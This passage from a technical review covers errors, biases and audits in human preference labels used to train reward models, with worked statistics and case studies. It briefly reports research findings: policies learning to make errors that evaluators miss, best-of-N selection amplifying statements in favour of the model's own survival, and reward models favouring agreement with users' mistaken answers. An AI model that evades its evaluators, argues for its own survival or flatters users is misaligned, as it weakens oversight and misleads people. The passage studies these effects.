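Shapira and colleagues measured how common such biases are, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show that rater bias caused the high scores, since a reward model may also fail to identify the correct answer.

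Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when people label responses to their own prompts, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it. They did not test this, but thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot come from the people who wrote the prompts.

### Biases that the policy brings into the labels

The policy being trained usually writes the outputs that raters compare, so its tendencies can affect the labels. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, models learned to produce errors that evaluators missed. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes another way the policy can affect labels, which can occur even when every label is correct.

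Researchers trained a model to answer certain prompts with either good responses that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the chosen response contained the keyword in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%. This imbalance came from the difference in quality, since GPT-4.1 usually preferred the response without the keyword when two were otherwise similar. When people labelled responses in the same way, the imbalance was similar (36% against 1.3%). A comparison label records which response won but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as the quality.

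The share of responses with the keyword rose from 19% to 100% after training on these labels. Best-of-16 selection also amplified more worrying biases, including sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Nike, and statements in favour of the model's own survival. Even when biased responses were only slightly better, best-of-16 selection tripled the bias rate, from 11% to 33%. When Hahm and colleagues mixed such pairs into ordinary preference data, 5% of the dataset was enough for the reward model to amplify the bias.

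More careful checking would not have prevented this, because the raters were right to prefer the better responses. To prevent it, raters would need to compare responses of similar quality where only one has the habit, or answer a separate question about the habit. Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias on purpose, and leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. Milder versions seem plausible, for instance if a model's most accurate answers also tend to be its longest.

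### Pressures that many raters share

Different raters' mistakes cancel out only if they go in different directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions may push many raters the same way at once, since raters often work for the same few contractors, on similar schedules and with similar material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect distressing work to make raters start favouring responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no data on preference raters yet. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, which may involve some of the same companies and workers.

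Under their model, a modest shift in the labels could affect the policy. If a share f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a validating response by δ, the probability across all labels rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, this raises the probability from 50% to 53% and the fitted score gap from 0 to 0.12. At β = 10, that gap would multiply the odds of the validating response by 3.3.

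The average shift remains even if raters' judgements are otherwise independent. If raters in the same group also make similar judgements, their labels give the developer less information than the same number of independent labels would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. They assume the correlation, because nobody has measured it among preference raters.

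The same reasoning applies to ordinary pressures such as deadlines. In the polish example, if a rushed week cuts the share of checked labels from 50% to 30%, the share naming the correct answer falls from 60% to 44%. Any reward model fitted to that week's labels alone would score the wrong answer higher, even though each rater may have changed only slightly. Developers who keep timestamps and rater identities can look for such shifts. The hypothesis of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk loses support if label patterns stay stable over long sessions and busy periods after the developer accounts for changes in topic, model and instructions.

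## Deciding whether a batch of labels may be used for training

A developer with a finished batch of labels can train on it immediately or audit it first, by checking a sample and holding the batch back if too many labels are wrong. The cheapest audits use only the rates at which raters agree or accept, which are already in the log. Auditing correctness requires new work from people who know the subject. Most objections to auditing apply far more to one of these two kinds of audit than to the other.

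### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which an AI model scored several answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. The team behind Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, trained it on preference pairs that ranked answers by the dataset's "overall score". In November 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the examples by score and read some of those at the top. Several bad answers had the maximum score of 10, even though the written critiques that came with those scores were highly negative.

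Argilla soon found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000. It reported the bug to UltraFeedback's maintainers and told the Zephyr team, according to the documentation for *notus-7b-v1*, a model Argilla trained afterwards.

Argilla reports that replacing the overall score with the average of four other ratings in the dataset (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following) changed the preferred response in about 50% of cases. Wu writes that correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, but the 2,000 faulty examples can affect at most about 3% of the prompts, so most of the change came from measuring quality differently. Argilla made the switch without waiting for corrected scores, and left open which measure would work better once the bug was fixed.

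Reading the data exposed this bug, which no agreement statistic would have caught because a processing fault produces the same wrong score every time. If 3% of prompts were affected, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Sorting by score found them even faster.

### Whether testing the trained model is enough

A developer could skip the audit and test the finished model, on the grounds that label errors matter only if they change what the model does. Argilla's follow-up gives this view some support. It trained a model called Notus with Zephyr's recipe, so that the preference data were the only difference between the two:

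| Test | Zephyr, original labels | Notus, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (share of comparisons won) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven other benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |

About half of the chosen answers had changed, and the results hardly moved. The two sets of labels may have been about equally good. But if replacing half of the chosen answers moves a benchmark score by less than a point, the benchmark is unlikely to reveal a fault in 3% of them. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench also rely on AI judges, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the AI model that scored the data.

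Reward-model accuracy is no more sensitive, since it barely fell when Wu flipped 10% of the labels. Wu detected flips with two more demanding tests. Comparing several reward models trained on the flipped labels with several trained on the originals revealed even 10% flips. Comparing a single model of each kind worked reliably when at least 20% of the labels were flipped. Both tests need a trustworthy set of labels for comparison, which a developer can get only by checking labels.

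Finding the cause is also harder after training. Before training, a bad label is one row in a table that records the rater and the time. A trained model that flatters its users may have learned to do so from the labels, the reward model, the choice of prompts or some combination, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Even when the labels are the cause, the developer has to find the bad ones and then repeat every later step.

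Audits can miss problems. Argilla had curated several hundred UltraFeedback examples by hand without noticing that the dataset contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the seven benchmarks in the average above. It had been checking the dataset's scores, not the source of the prompts. Outside researchers pointed out the overlap, which made both models' TruthfulQA results unreliable. An audit of correctness would also pass the labels in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, which were right but still taught the model a bias. A developer therefore needs to test the finished model even when the labels pass the audit.

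Auditing labels before every round is impractical for some training loops. Cursor, for example, retrains its Tab model on fresh clicks within two hours. A developer with such a loop can instead check a random sample of incoming labels every day and stop training when the error rate passes a limit. The model will train on some bad labels before then, which is tolerable if the previous model is easy to restore.

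### What audits cost, and whom they penalise

The most practical objection to rechecking a sample of labels is the expert time it takes. In Jain and colleagues' later round of fact-checking, raters completed about 13 items an hour. At that speed, 10,000 labels take about 770 hours. Rechecking 400 of them takes about 31 hours, or 4% of the original time, plus the time to settle disagreements. Harder judgements take far longer. Baig and colleagues needed nearly an hour of expert time for each pair of research proposals they kept, so 400 such pairs would take almost 400 hours.

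However, the cost of checking does not grow with the batch, because a random sample of 400 gives nearly the same precision for a million labels as for 10,000. The objection is strongest for small batches of difficult judgements, where a developer may be able to afford only 50 checks. Four errors in 50 would put the error rate anywhere between 3% and 19%, so a sample that small can reveal little more than a very high error rate.

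Auditing only rater agreement can make labels worse. In the earlier example, 30% of labels come from raters who check the facts, and the other raters choose a polished but wrong answer 80% of the time. On such pairs, a rater who checks will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 44% of the time, compared with 56% for a rater who always picks the polished answer. A developer who drops raters with low agreement would therefore remove the careful ones first. Agreement checks also would not remove the shared biases that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect working conditions to cause.

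Agreement targets can also remove minority preferences. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as evidence that inconsistent answers push the results in a particular direction, and argue that developers should establish whether labels record real preferences before deciding how to combine them. But the result is also a reason for caution about filters, because a rule that sounds neutral changed many verdicts. Removing the same number of raters at random would flip some verdicts too, so developers should make that comparison before attributing the changes to inconsistent raters.

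Ghafouri and colleagues do not treat every unusual answer as noise. They distinguish four kinds of response and recommend a different treatment for each:

| Kind of response | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | The same rater gives very different answers to the same item, such as a routine greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Preference formed on the spot | The answer changes with the wording or context | Improve the task and interpret the label with caution |
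| Fault in the task | Raters understand "helpful" in different ways | Fix the instructions or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The answer survives repetition and rewording | Train on it, and represent disagreement instead of averaging it away |

An audit of correctness can protect minority preferences better than an agreement target can, provided that the checker may answer "no right answer". A preference for the tender birthday poem over the funny one then counts as neither an error nor a success. Other labels are contested less obviously. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that a widely used version of UltraFeedback collapses its four ratings into one winner per prompt, which forces a choice whenever the more helpful answer is less safe. Calling such a label wrong means disagreeing with that choice, so the developer has to decide whether helpfulness or safety takes priority before the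 audit starts.

Raters can game the checks they know about. If a 97% acceptance rate triggers a review, a rater who reads nothing can lower their rate to 90% by rejecting every tenth output, which adds rejections of sound outputs to the labels. Raters can also game seeded errors they know about. A random sample drawn after the raters have finished is much harder to game, because they can't tell which labels it will include. Raters may still learn what the checkers like, which is one reason to change checkers and require them to cite evidence.

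Developers can game audits too, by drawing a second sample when the first one fails or by raising the limit after seeing the result. The remedy is to write down the rules before the audit and record every sample.

Agreement and acceptance rates are useful for choosing which labels to check, but neither should be used to decide whether a batch passes. Checking correctness before training is worth the effort when the batch is large, when other people will reuse it, or when later tests would miss the likely errors. How much this checking improves the trained model is uncertain. Argilla's comparison is the closest thing to a trial, and its benchmark gain was under a point.

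### Borrowing from factory inspection

In acceptance sampling, a buyer who receives a crate of 10,000 bolts measures a random sample and accepts the crate if the number of defective bolts is no higher than a limit fixed in advance, called the acceptance number. This method makes explicit the risks of rejecting a good crate and of accepting a bad one.

Suppose a developer wants no more than 10% of labels to be wrong and checks 400. One possible rule passes the batch if the observed error rate is at most 10%, which means up to 40 errors. A stricter rule requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 10%, which allows up to 28. The table shows how often each rule passes a batch:

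| True share of wrong labels | Up to 40 errors allowed | Up to 28 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | 97% |
| 6% | over 99% | 83% |
| 8% | 94% | 26% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% |
| 12% | 12% | under 0.1% |

The lenient rule passes one in eight batches in which 12% of the labels are wrong. The strict rule almost never passes such a batch, but it holds back three in four batches in which 8% are wrong, which is within the limit. A larger sample reduces both risks. The developer would have to check about 1,700 labels for the strict rule to pass four in five batches in which 8% are wrong.

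Checking in two stages often requires checking fewer labels. The developer might check 400 labels, pass the batch if there are 28 errors or fewer, fail it if there are more than 50, and check another 1,200 labels if there are 29 to 50. The developer has to set this plan before counting any errors. Each extra check adds another chance of passing a bad batch, so if two checks each carry a 2.5% risk of doing so, the total risk can be up to 5%.

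The person checking the labels can also be wrong. If 8% of labels are wrong and the checker independently makes a mistake on 3% of items, the checker will disagree with 10.5% of the labels. Someone should settle each disagreement with evidence before the developer counts it as a labeling error.

A few raters may make most of the errors. This does not bias an estimate of the batch's error rate as long as the sample is random, but the next batch's error rate may be quite different if it comes from different raters.

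### One batch of 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparison labels, one per pair, on questions about documents such as leases. Before looking at any results, the developer decides that the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate must be below 10%, both for the whole batch and for each type of label that seems risky. The 10% limit is only an illustration. A developer of a medical assistant might choose 1%, and would need about 370 checks with no errors under the same rule.

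Four types of labels, or strata, are risky: labels on close pairs, where the rater called one output only slightly better; labels on pairs with long outputs; labels given faster than anyone could have read the text; and labels from raters who approve nearly every output. The developer draws 400 labels at random. Experts judge those pairs again without seeing the first label, and another expert settles disagreements by citing the document.

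| Labels | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 5.7% to 11.1% |
| Close pairs | 100 | 24 | 24.0% | 16.7% to 33.2% |
| All other pairs | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 1.4% to 5.2% |
| Long outputs | 120 | 11 | 9.2% | 5.2% to 15.7% |
| Fast labels | 80 | 12 | 15.0% | 8.8% to 24.4% |
| Raters who approve nearly everything | 90 | 9 | 10.0% | 5.4% to 17.9% |

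(A label can belong to several strata, so the errors in the rows add up to more than 32.)

The error rate of 8% is below the limit, but the interval extends above it, to 11.1%, so the sample does not show whether the batch is within the limit. Another 1,200 checks might settle the question. If the rate stayed at 8% across all 1,600 checks, the interval would run from 6.8% to 9.4%, and the batch as a whole would pass.

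The close pairs would still fail, because even the lower end of their interval, 16.7%, is above 10%. They are a quarter of the sample, so the batch contains about 2,500 of them, with roughly 600 wrong labels. The other 7,500 pairs contain about 200 wrong labels and pass, because the upper end of their interval is 5.2%.

The results for long outputs, fast labels and lenient raters are inconclusive. Fast labels look bad at 15%, but the interval includes 10%, and the rate may be high only because many fast labels are also on close pairs. The developer should check this by comparing fast and slow labels within the close pairs. With many strata, one or two will look bad by chance, so it is better to choose a few in advance.

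If the developer had deliberately checked extra close pairs, it would need to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the batch. Suppose close pairs made up 10% of the batch instead of 25%. With the same error rates in each group, the batch estimate would be 0.10 × 24% + 0.90 × 2.7% = 4.8%, not 8%.

The direction of the errors also matters. If 20 of the 24 wrong labels on close pairs chose the longer output, the raters probably favour length, and a reward model would learn this preference from their labels. Assuming the longer output is the worse one in half of all close pairs, random mistakes would favour the longer output in 20 or more of the 24 errors less than once in a thousand audits. If the errors showed no pattern, the reward model could still learn the right order, but it would need about 3.7 times as many labels on those pairs.

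The developer should hold back the close pairs and may use the rest. Close pairs train the reward model to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one, so the developer has reason to repair or replace them instead of just discarding them.

### The audit record

Someone who later finds a fault in the trained model needs to know what the developer checked. For this batch, one page could hold the essentials, with invented details for the entries that the example leaves open:

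| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Batch | 10,000 comparisons, one rater each; 60 raters; dates, prompt sources and versions of the model that wrote the outputs |
| Standard | The developer's own: correctness first, clarity second |
| What raters saw | Both outputs and the document, sides randomised, no AI verdict |
| Labels removed beforehand | 240 "can't tell" answers, which went to other raters |
| Limit | Upper end of the 95% interval below 10%, overall and for each stratum; written down before sampling |
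| Sample | 400 at random, drawn after labelling ended; the only sample drawn |
| Checkers | Two tenancy lawyers, blind to the first label; a third settled disagreements from the document |
| Overall result | 32 of 400 wrong (8.0%, interval 5.7% to 11.1%) |
| Strata | Counts and intervals for all four, including the inconclusive ones |
| Direction of errors | 20 of 24 errors on close pairs favoured the longer output |
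| No right answer | 11 of 400, counted separately and not as errors |
| Agreement | Full table of counts for the first and second labels, before anyone settled disagreements |
| Acceptance and catch rate | 94% of outputs approved; raters caught 41 of 60 seeded errors |
| Decision | Close pairs held back, 7,500 other pairs released; name and date |
| Not checked | Overlap with benchmarks; errors that all three lawyers would miss |

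The last row would have helped with UltraFeedback, because a reader would have known that nobody had looked for benchmark prompts.

### What developers publish about their labels

Dataset papers mostly report agreement between raters. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gives percentage agreement for two groups of raters, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 paper leads with a kappa calculated after filtering. NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference paper is more informative because it also gives the kappa before filtering. None of these figures estimates how many labels are wrong.

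Argilla's documentation for Notus is unusually open about the faults Argilla found. It describes the bug, the number of examples affected, the benchmark prompts accidentally used in training, and the question Argilla had not resolved. But we can't infer the error rate of the remaining examples from the number of known bad ones. Baig and colleagues do estimate how accurate their human labels are, and they report how many comparisons they based the estimate on, but their dataset has only 92 pairs. Anthropic's published catch rate is for people approving a coding agent's commands, not for preference labels.

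Outsiders often can't do the audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets available to researchers often have timestamps but do not reliably identify raters. Workload, breaks and the material a rater saw earlier are usually missing. Without rater identities, nobody outside the company can pick out the raters who approve everything. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to build checks into the dataset by repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and randomising the order. Anyone could then measure consistency, though estimating an error rate would still require a trusted standard.

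### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on data quality and automation bias for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, but as of December 2026 these rules do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates when it amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards were late. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

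Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Developers must handle annotation, labelling and cleaning appropriately, among other steps. The data must suit the system's intended purpose, be representative enough for it, and have as few errors and gaps as possible. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) quotes this central requirement, which the 2026 amendment did not change. A recital to the Act makes clear that the requirement includes labels. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not mention agreement between raters. A developer would have to choose a limit and justify it, and an audit record would be natural evidence.

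Article 10 does not cover most preference labels for general chatbots, because training on human feedback does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate obligations since 2 August 2025.

The 2026 amendment also affects audits for bias against a group. To find out whether a filter mostly removes raters of one religion or ethnic background, a developer may need sensitive personal data about the raters. A new Article 4a allows developers to use such data in exceptional cases and only when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. This permission covers systems that are not high-risk, but the article does not require developers of those systems to detect or correct such bias.

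Article 14 requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing its use remain aware of automation bias. This does not cover a paid rater who compares outputs before release, but it can still matter for labels. If a recruiter approves an AI system's shortlists and the provider trains the next version on those approvals, the recruiter is both an overseer under Article 14 and a source of training data under Article 10. Awareness may not be enough in either role, since Jain and colleagues' raters relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker despite several on-screen warnings.

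## Repairing or replacing labels that fail

A developer who holds back part of a batch can repair the labels, collect new ones or stop relying on raters for that task. The right choice depends on what the audit found. For instance, giving careless raters less weight helps if a few people made most of the errors, but does harm if nearly everyone made the same errors.

### Giving careless raters less weight

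*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The method alternates between estimating the true labels from the current error rates and updating the error rates from those estimated labels. For accept/reject labels, each rater's error table has two entries, the catch rate and the false rejection rate. For comparisons with randomised sides, one error rate per rater is enough.

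Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label the same 1,000 pairs and make mistakes independently. Ana picks the better output 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla each do so 60% of the time. A majority vote would be right on 79% of pairs, which is worse than Ana alone. The developer sees only the labels. All three raters agree on 340 pairs, Ana is outvoted on 180, and Ben and Carla are each outvoted on 240.

The method first treats the majority verdict as the truth. Ana matches it on 82% of pairs, and Ben and Carla on 76%. When the other two outvote Ana, the odds that she is right are

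(0.82 / 0.18) / (0.76 / 0.24)² = 0.45,

which is a probability of 31%. The method then replaces the majority verdicts with such probabilities, recalculates everyone's accuracy, and repeats:

| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Carla's | Probability that Ana is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

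The method, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", uses Ana's label from the sixth round on whenever the others outvote her, so its labels are correct for 90% of pairs. It can identify her as the best rater because she agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while they agree with each other on only 52%.

For accept/reject labels, the same reasoning gives each rater a weight of

log [h(1 − f) / ((1 − h)f)].

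A rater who rejects at random has h = f and a weight of zero, so that person's approvals no longer count as evidence.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting on simulated raters. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often. Its advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points when no rater was adversarial, and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as raters who accept too much do. However, the simulated raters voted independently, as the method assumes.

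When most raters share an error, the method identifies the wrong raters as reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are defective, and 10 of them are obviously so. Ben and Carla reject only those 10. Ana checks properly and rejects 80 defective outputs, including the obvious ones. The method estimates that only 10 outputs are defective, that Ben and Carla never make mistakes, and that Ana wrongly rejects about 7% of sound outputs. These estimates fit the labels perfectly, so the developer could not tell from the labels that the true defect rate is ten times higher.

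Shared errors can mislead the method even with the right error rates. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, constructed an example with three AI judges, two of which usually vote alike. For one combination of votes, the true probability of a positive label is 3.8%, but assuming independence gives 96.8%. The example proves that the verdict can reverse, but it doesn't show that this happens often, since that combination comes up on only about one item in 400. Balasubramanian and colleagues also built models that estimate which judges vote alike, and these did better than the standard methods on three real datasets.

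Trusted labels offer some protection. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels, rather than the classifiers' votes, to set the starting error tables for two AI classifiers. A developer can go further by keeping the expert labels from the audit fixed in every round. In the example above, a few dozen expert labels on outputs that only Ana rejected would show that she was usually right.

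The method also needs several labels per item, but many preference datasets have only one. An alternative is to estimate rater reliability while fitting the scores. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the score gap by a trust value for each rater. A value of zero means the rater's choices are random, and a negative value means the rater tends to pick the worse output, as one of the contractors interviewed by 404 Media admitted doing. But reversing the sign of every trust value and every score gives exactly the same predictions, so the labels alone can't show which group of raters tends to pick the worse output. A few trusted labels also resolve this ambiguity.

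### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters read carefully and still have no settled preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a spectrum of responses from "non-attitudes" (no real preference) to genuine preferences, and they looked for these kinds of response in two datasets.

Researchers examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as faults in the task and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same neutral answer to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers chose these categories based on their own reading of each exchange. They would probably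 have classed a careless click on the Kanye question as a preference formed on the spot, because people can have a view on that question.

The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

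Removing the most inconsistent raters flips fewer majority verdicts on harm than the reported 18.6%, according to the paper's appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from only the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Only adding the two counts gives a share close to 18.6%. The reported 13.2-point shift in average ratings is also the difference between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

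Verdicts in PluriHarms are unusually easy to flip because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. The raters also judged requests, not model outputs, so neither figure applies directly to preference labels.

The filter removes a point of view as well as noise, because the less consistent raters were also more permissive. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Part of that correlation may come from how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency for this test. Instead of using repeated items, they compared the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt at 90 therefore counts as consistent, while someone who rates a question about prevention differently from a request for instructions can count as inconsistent.

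Demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so this filter need not remove any one group. But Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters gave somewhat lower harm ratings, so a filter that favours strict raters could reduce these groups' influence. The legitimacy of removing raters depends on whether they are applying the designers' standard or representing a public. Coyne notes that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none.

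Exact repeats are a safer way to measure consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person, which adds about 5% to the cost. This many repeats can identify people who answer at random, but a rater who gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate from 53% to 89%, so developers should be slow to exclude individuals. If many raters contradict themselves on the same items, rewording the question or offering "no preference" is a better remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting by these measures improves a reward model.

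### Correcting for random flips

If labels flip at random and the developer knows how often, a change to the loss can undo the average effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed it for direct preference optimisation, and it works for reward models too. Write L(a,b) for the ordinary loss on a label that names a as better than b. The corrected loss for that label is

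[(1 − ε)L(a,b) − εL(b,a)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose a careful rater would have named a. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label also names a, and the developer uses the formula as written. With probability ε the label names b, and the two losses change places. In the average, the terms in L(b,a) cancel, which leaves

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(a,b) / (1 − 2ε) = L(a,b),

because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over possible flips is the loss the developer would have computed from the unflipped label.

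When a scores 1 higher than b and the flip rate is 10%, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label that names a and 1.31 for one that names b. The corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If a is the correct label, 90% of labels name a and 10% name b, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for the correct label.

The correction restores the score gaps that random flips shrink, but it adds no information, so the developer needs as many extra labels as before. The developer also needs the right flip rate. Suppose careful raters prefer a 80% of the time and the true flip rate is 10%, so that 74% of labels name a:

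| Flip rate the developer assumes | Preference for a that the model learns | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% | none fits | grows without limit |

Assuming too low a rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates the preference. If the assumed rate is above 26%, the loss has no minimum, so training keeps widening the gap. A developer who is unsure of the rate should use a figure near the lower end of the audit's interval.

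Correcting labels with a single error rate does more harm when errors depend on the item. In the audited batch of 10,000 labels, the error rate was 24% for close pairs and 2.7% for the rest, or 8% overall. Using 8% everywhere undercorrects the close pairs and overcorrects the rest. On an easy pair that 99% of careful raters would decide the same way, about 96% of labels are for the better output, which the correction raises to an impossible 105%. The correction also worsens systematic errors. Where raters favour a polished but wrong answer and only 44% of labels are for the correct one, correcting for 10% random flips increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.24 to 0.30 in log-odds.

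Even when the true flip rate is known, correcting the loss may help only modestly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped 10–30% of labels at random and measured the resulting policies' win rates against a policy trained on the original labels, so 50% would mean the flips did no harm. Ordinary training averaged 40.7%, and the corrected loss, given the true flip rate, averaged 45.3%. Label smoothing, which adds the two losses where the correction subtracts them, did worse than no correction, at 36.8%. Weighting each label by its estimated reliability reached 53–55%. This beat training on the original labels, which suggests that some of those labels were already wrong or that the weighting helps for other reasons.

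### Repairing the hard items

When errors cluster in one kind of item, the most dependable remedy is to have experts relabel those items. The audited batch had about 2,500 close pairs, roughly 600 of them labelled wrongly. Relabelling all 2,500 would take about 190 hours at 13 items an hour, the speed of raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. If the experts err on 3% of items, the number of wrong labels on close pairs would fall from about 600 to 75, and the error rate of the whole batch from 8% to 2.8%.

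Collecting two more labels per pair from the original raters and taking a majority vote might cost less, but it would reduce the error rate on close pairs only to 14.5%, even if all mistakes were independent. The extra votes would help even less than that because most of the errors found on these pairs favoured the longer output.

Developers can also estimate which labels are likely to be wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate each pair's flip rate, the probability that its label is reversed, from the length of the responses, the predictability of their wording under the model, and the gap between their model scores. Training alternates between updating these flip rates and updating the policy. A label with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect, and one above 50% counts in favor of the other response.

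This method handles errors that depend on difficulty but is poorly suited to a bias towards length. It uses the size of the length difference, not which response is longer, so a label gets the same flip rate whether it picks the longer response or the shorter one. But if raters favour length, labels that pick the longer response are wrong more often. The flip rates also depend partly on the policy's own scores, so the method may treat correct labels as mistakes if the policy has learned to favour polish.

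*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* uses what raters know to adjust the Bradley–Terry formula for how well their answers are expected to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did. This approach can represent bias as well as random error, but the developer must already know what raters tend to get wrong. An expert audit can reveal this only if the experts don't share the raters' blind spots.

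In the largest published repair, Liu and colleagues used both people and AI to curate 40 million preference pairs for the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. In each of eight rounds, they tested a reward model on labels that people had verified, then looked for unverified pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. AI models relabelled those pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples. This process focused effort where the reward model was weakest and produced about a million pairs.

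To find out which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues compared different ways of curating the labels in the first round. Relabelling by AI alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting model, which may be chance, whereas human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI models human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. In a separate comparison, what the people had to work with made a large difference:

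| What the human verifiers had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written guidance on what to look for in each pair | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools, under a strict protocol | 3.2 |

Each group worked on a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on the three subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may not be real. The last gain is large enough to take seriously, and it suggests that a second opinion adds little without new evidence, though people who look things up probably also spend longer on each pair.

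Liu and colleagues used only AI to check the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One of their filters kept any label that matched the current reward model's ranking and sent only the others to AI judges. This saves a great deal of work, but a wrong label goes unchecked if the reward model has learned the same mistake. The pipeline did find many reversed labels. When Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs from the 14 million they had discarded and added these pairs to the training data, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Because benchmarks may share biases with public preference data, a developer who copies this method should also have experts check a random sample of the labels that the filter kept.

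### Tasks that raters cannot judge

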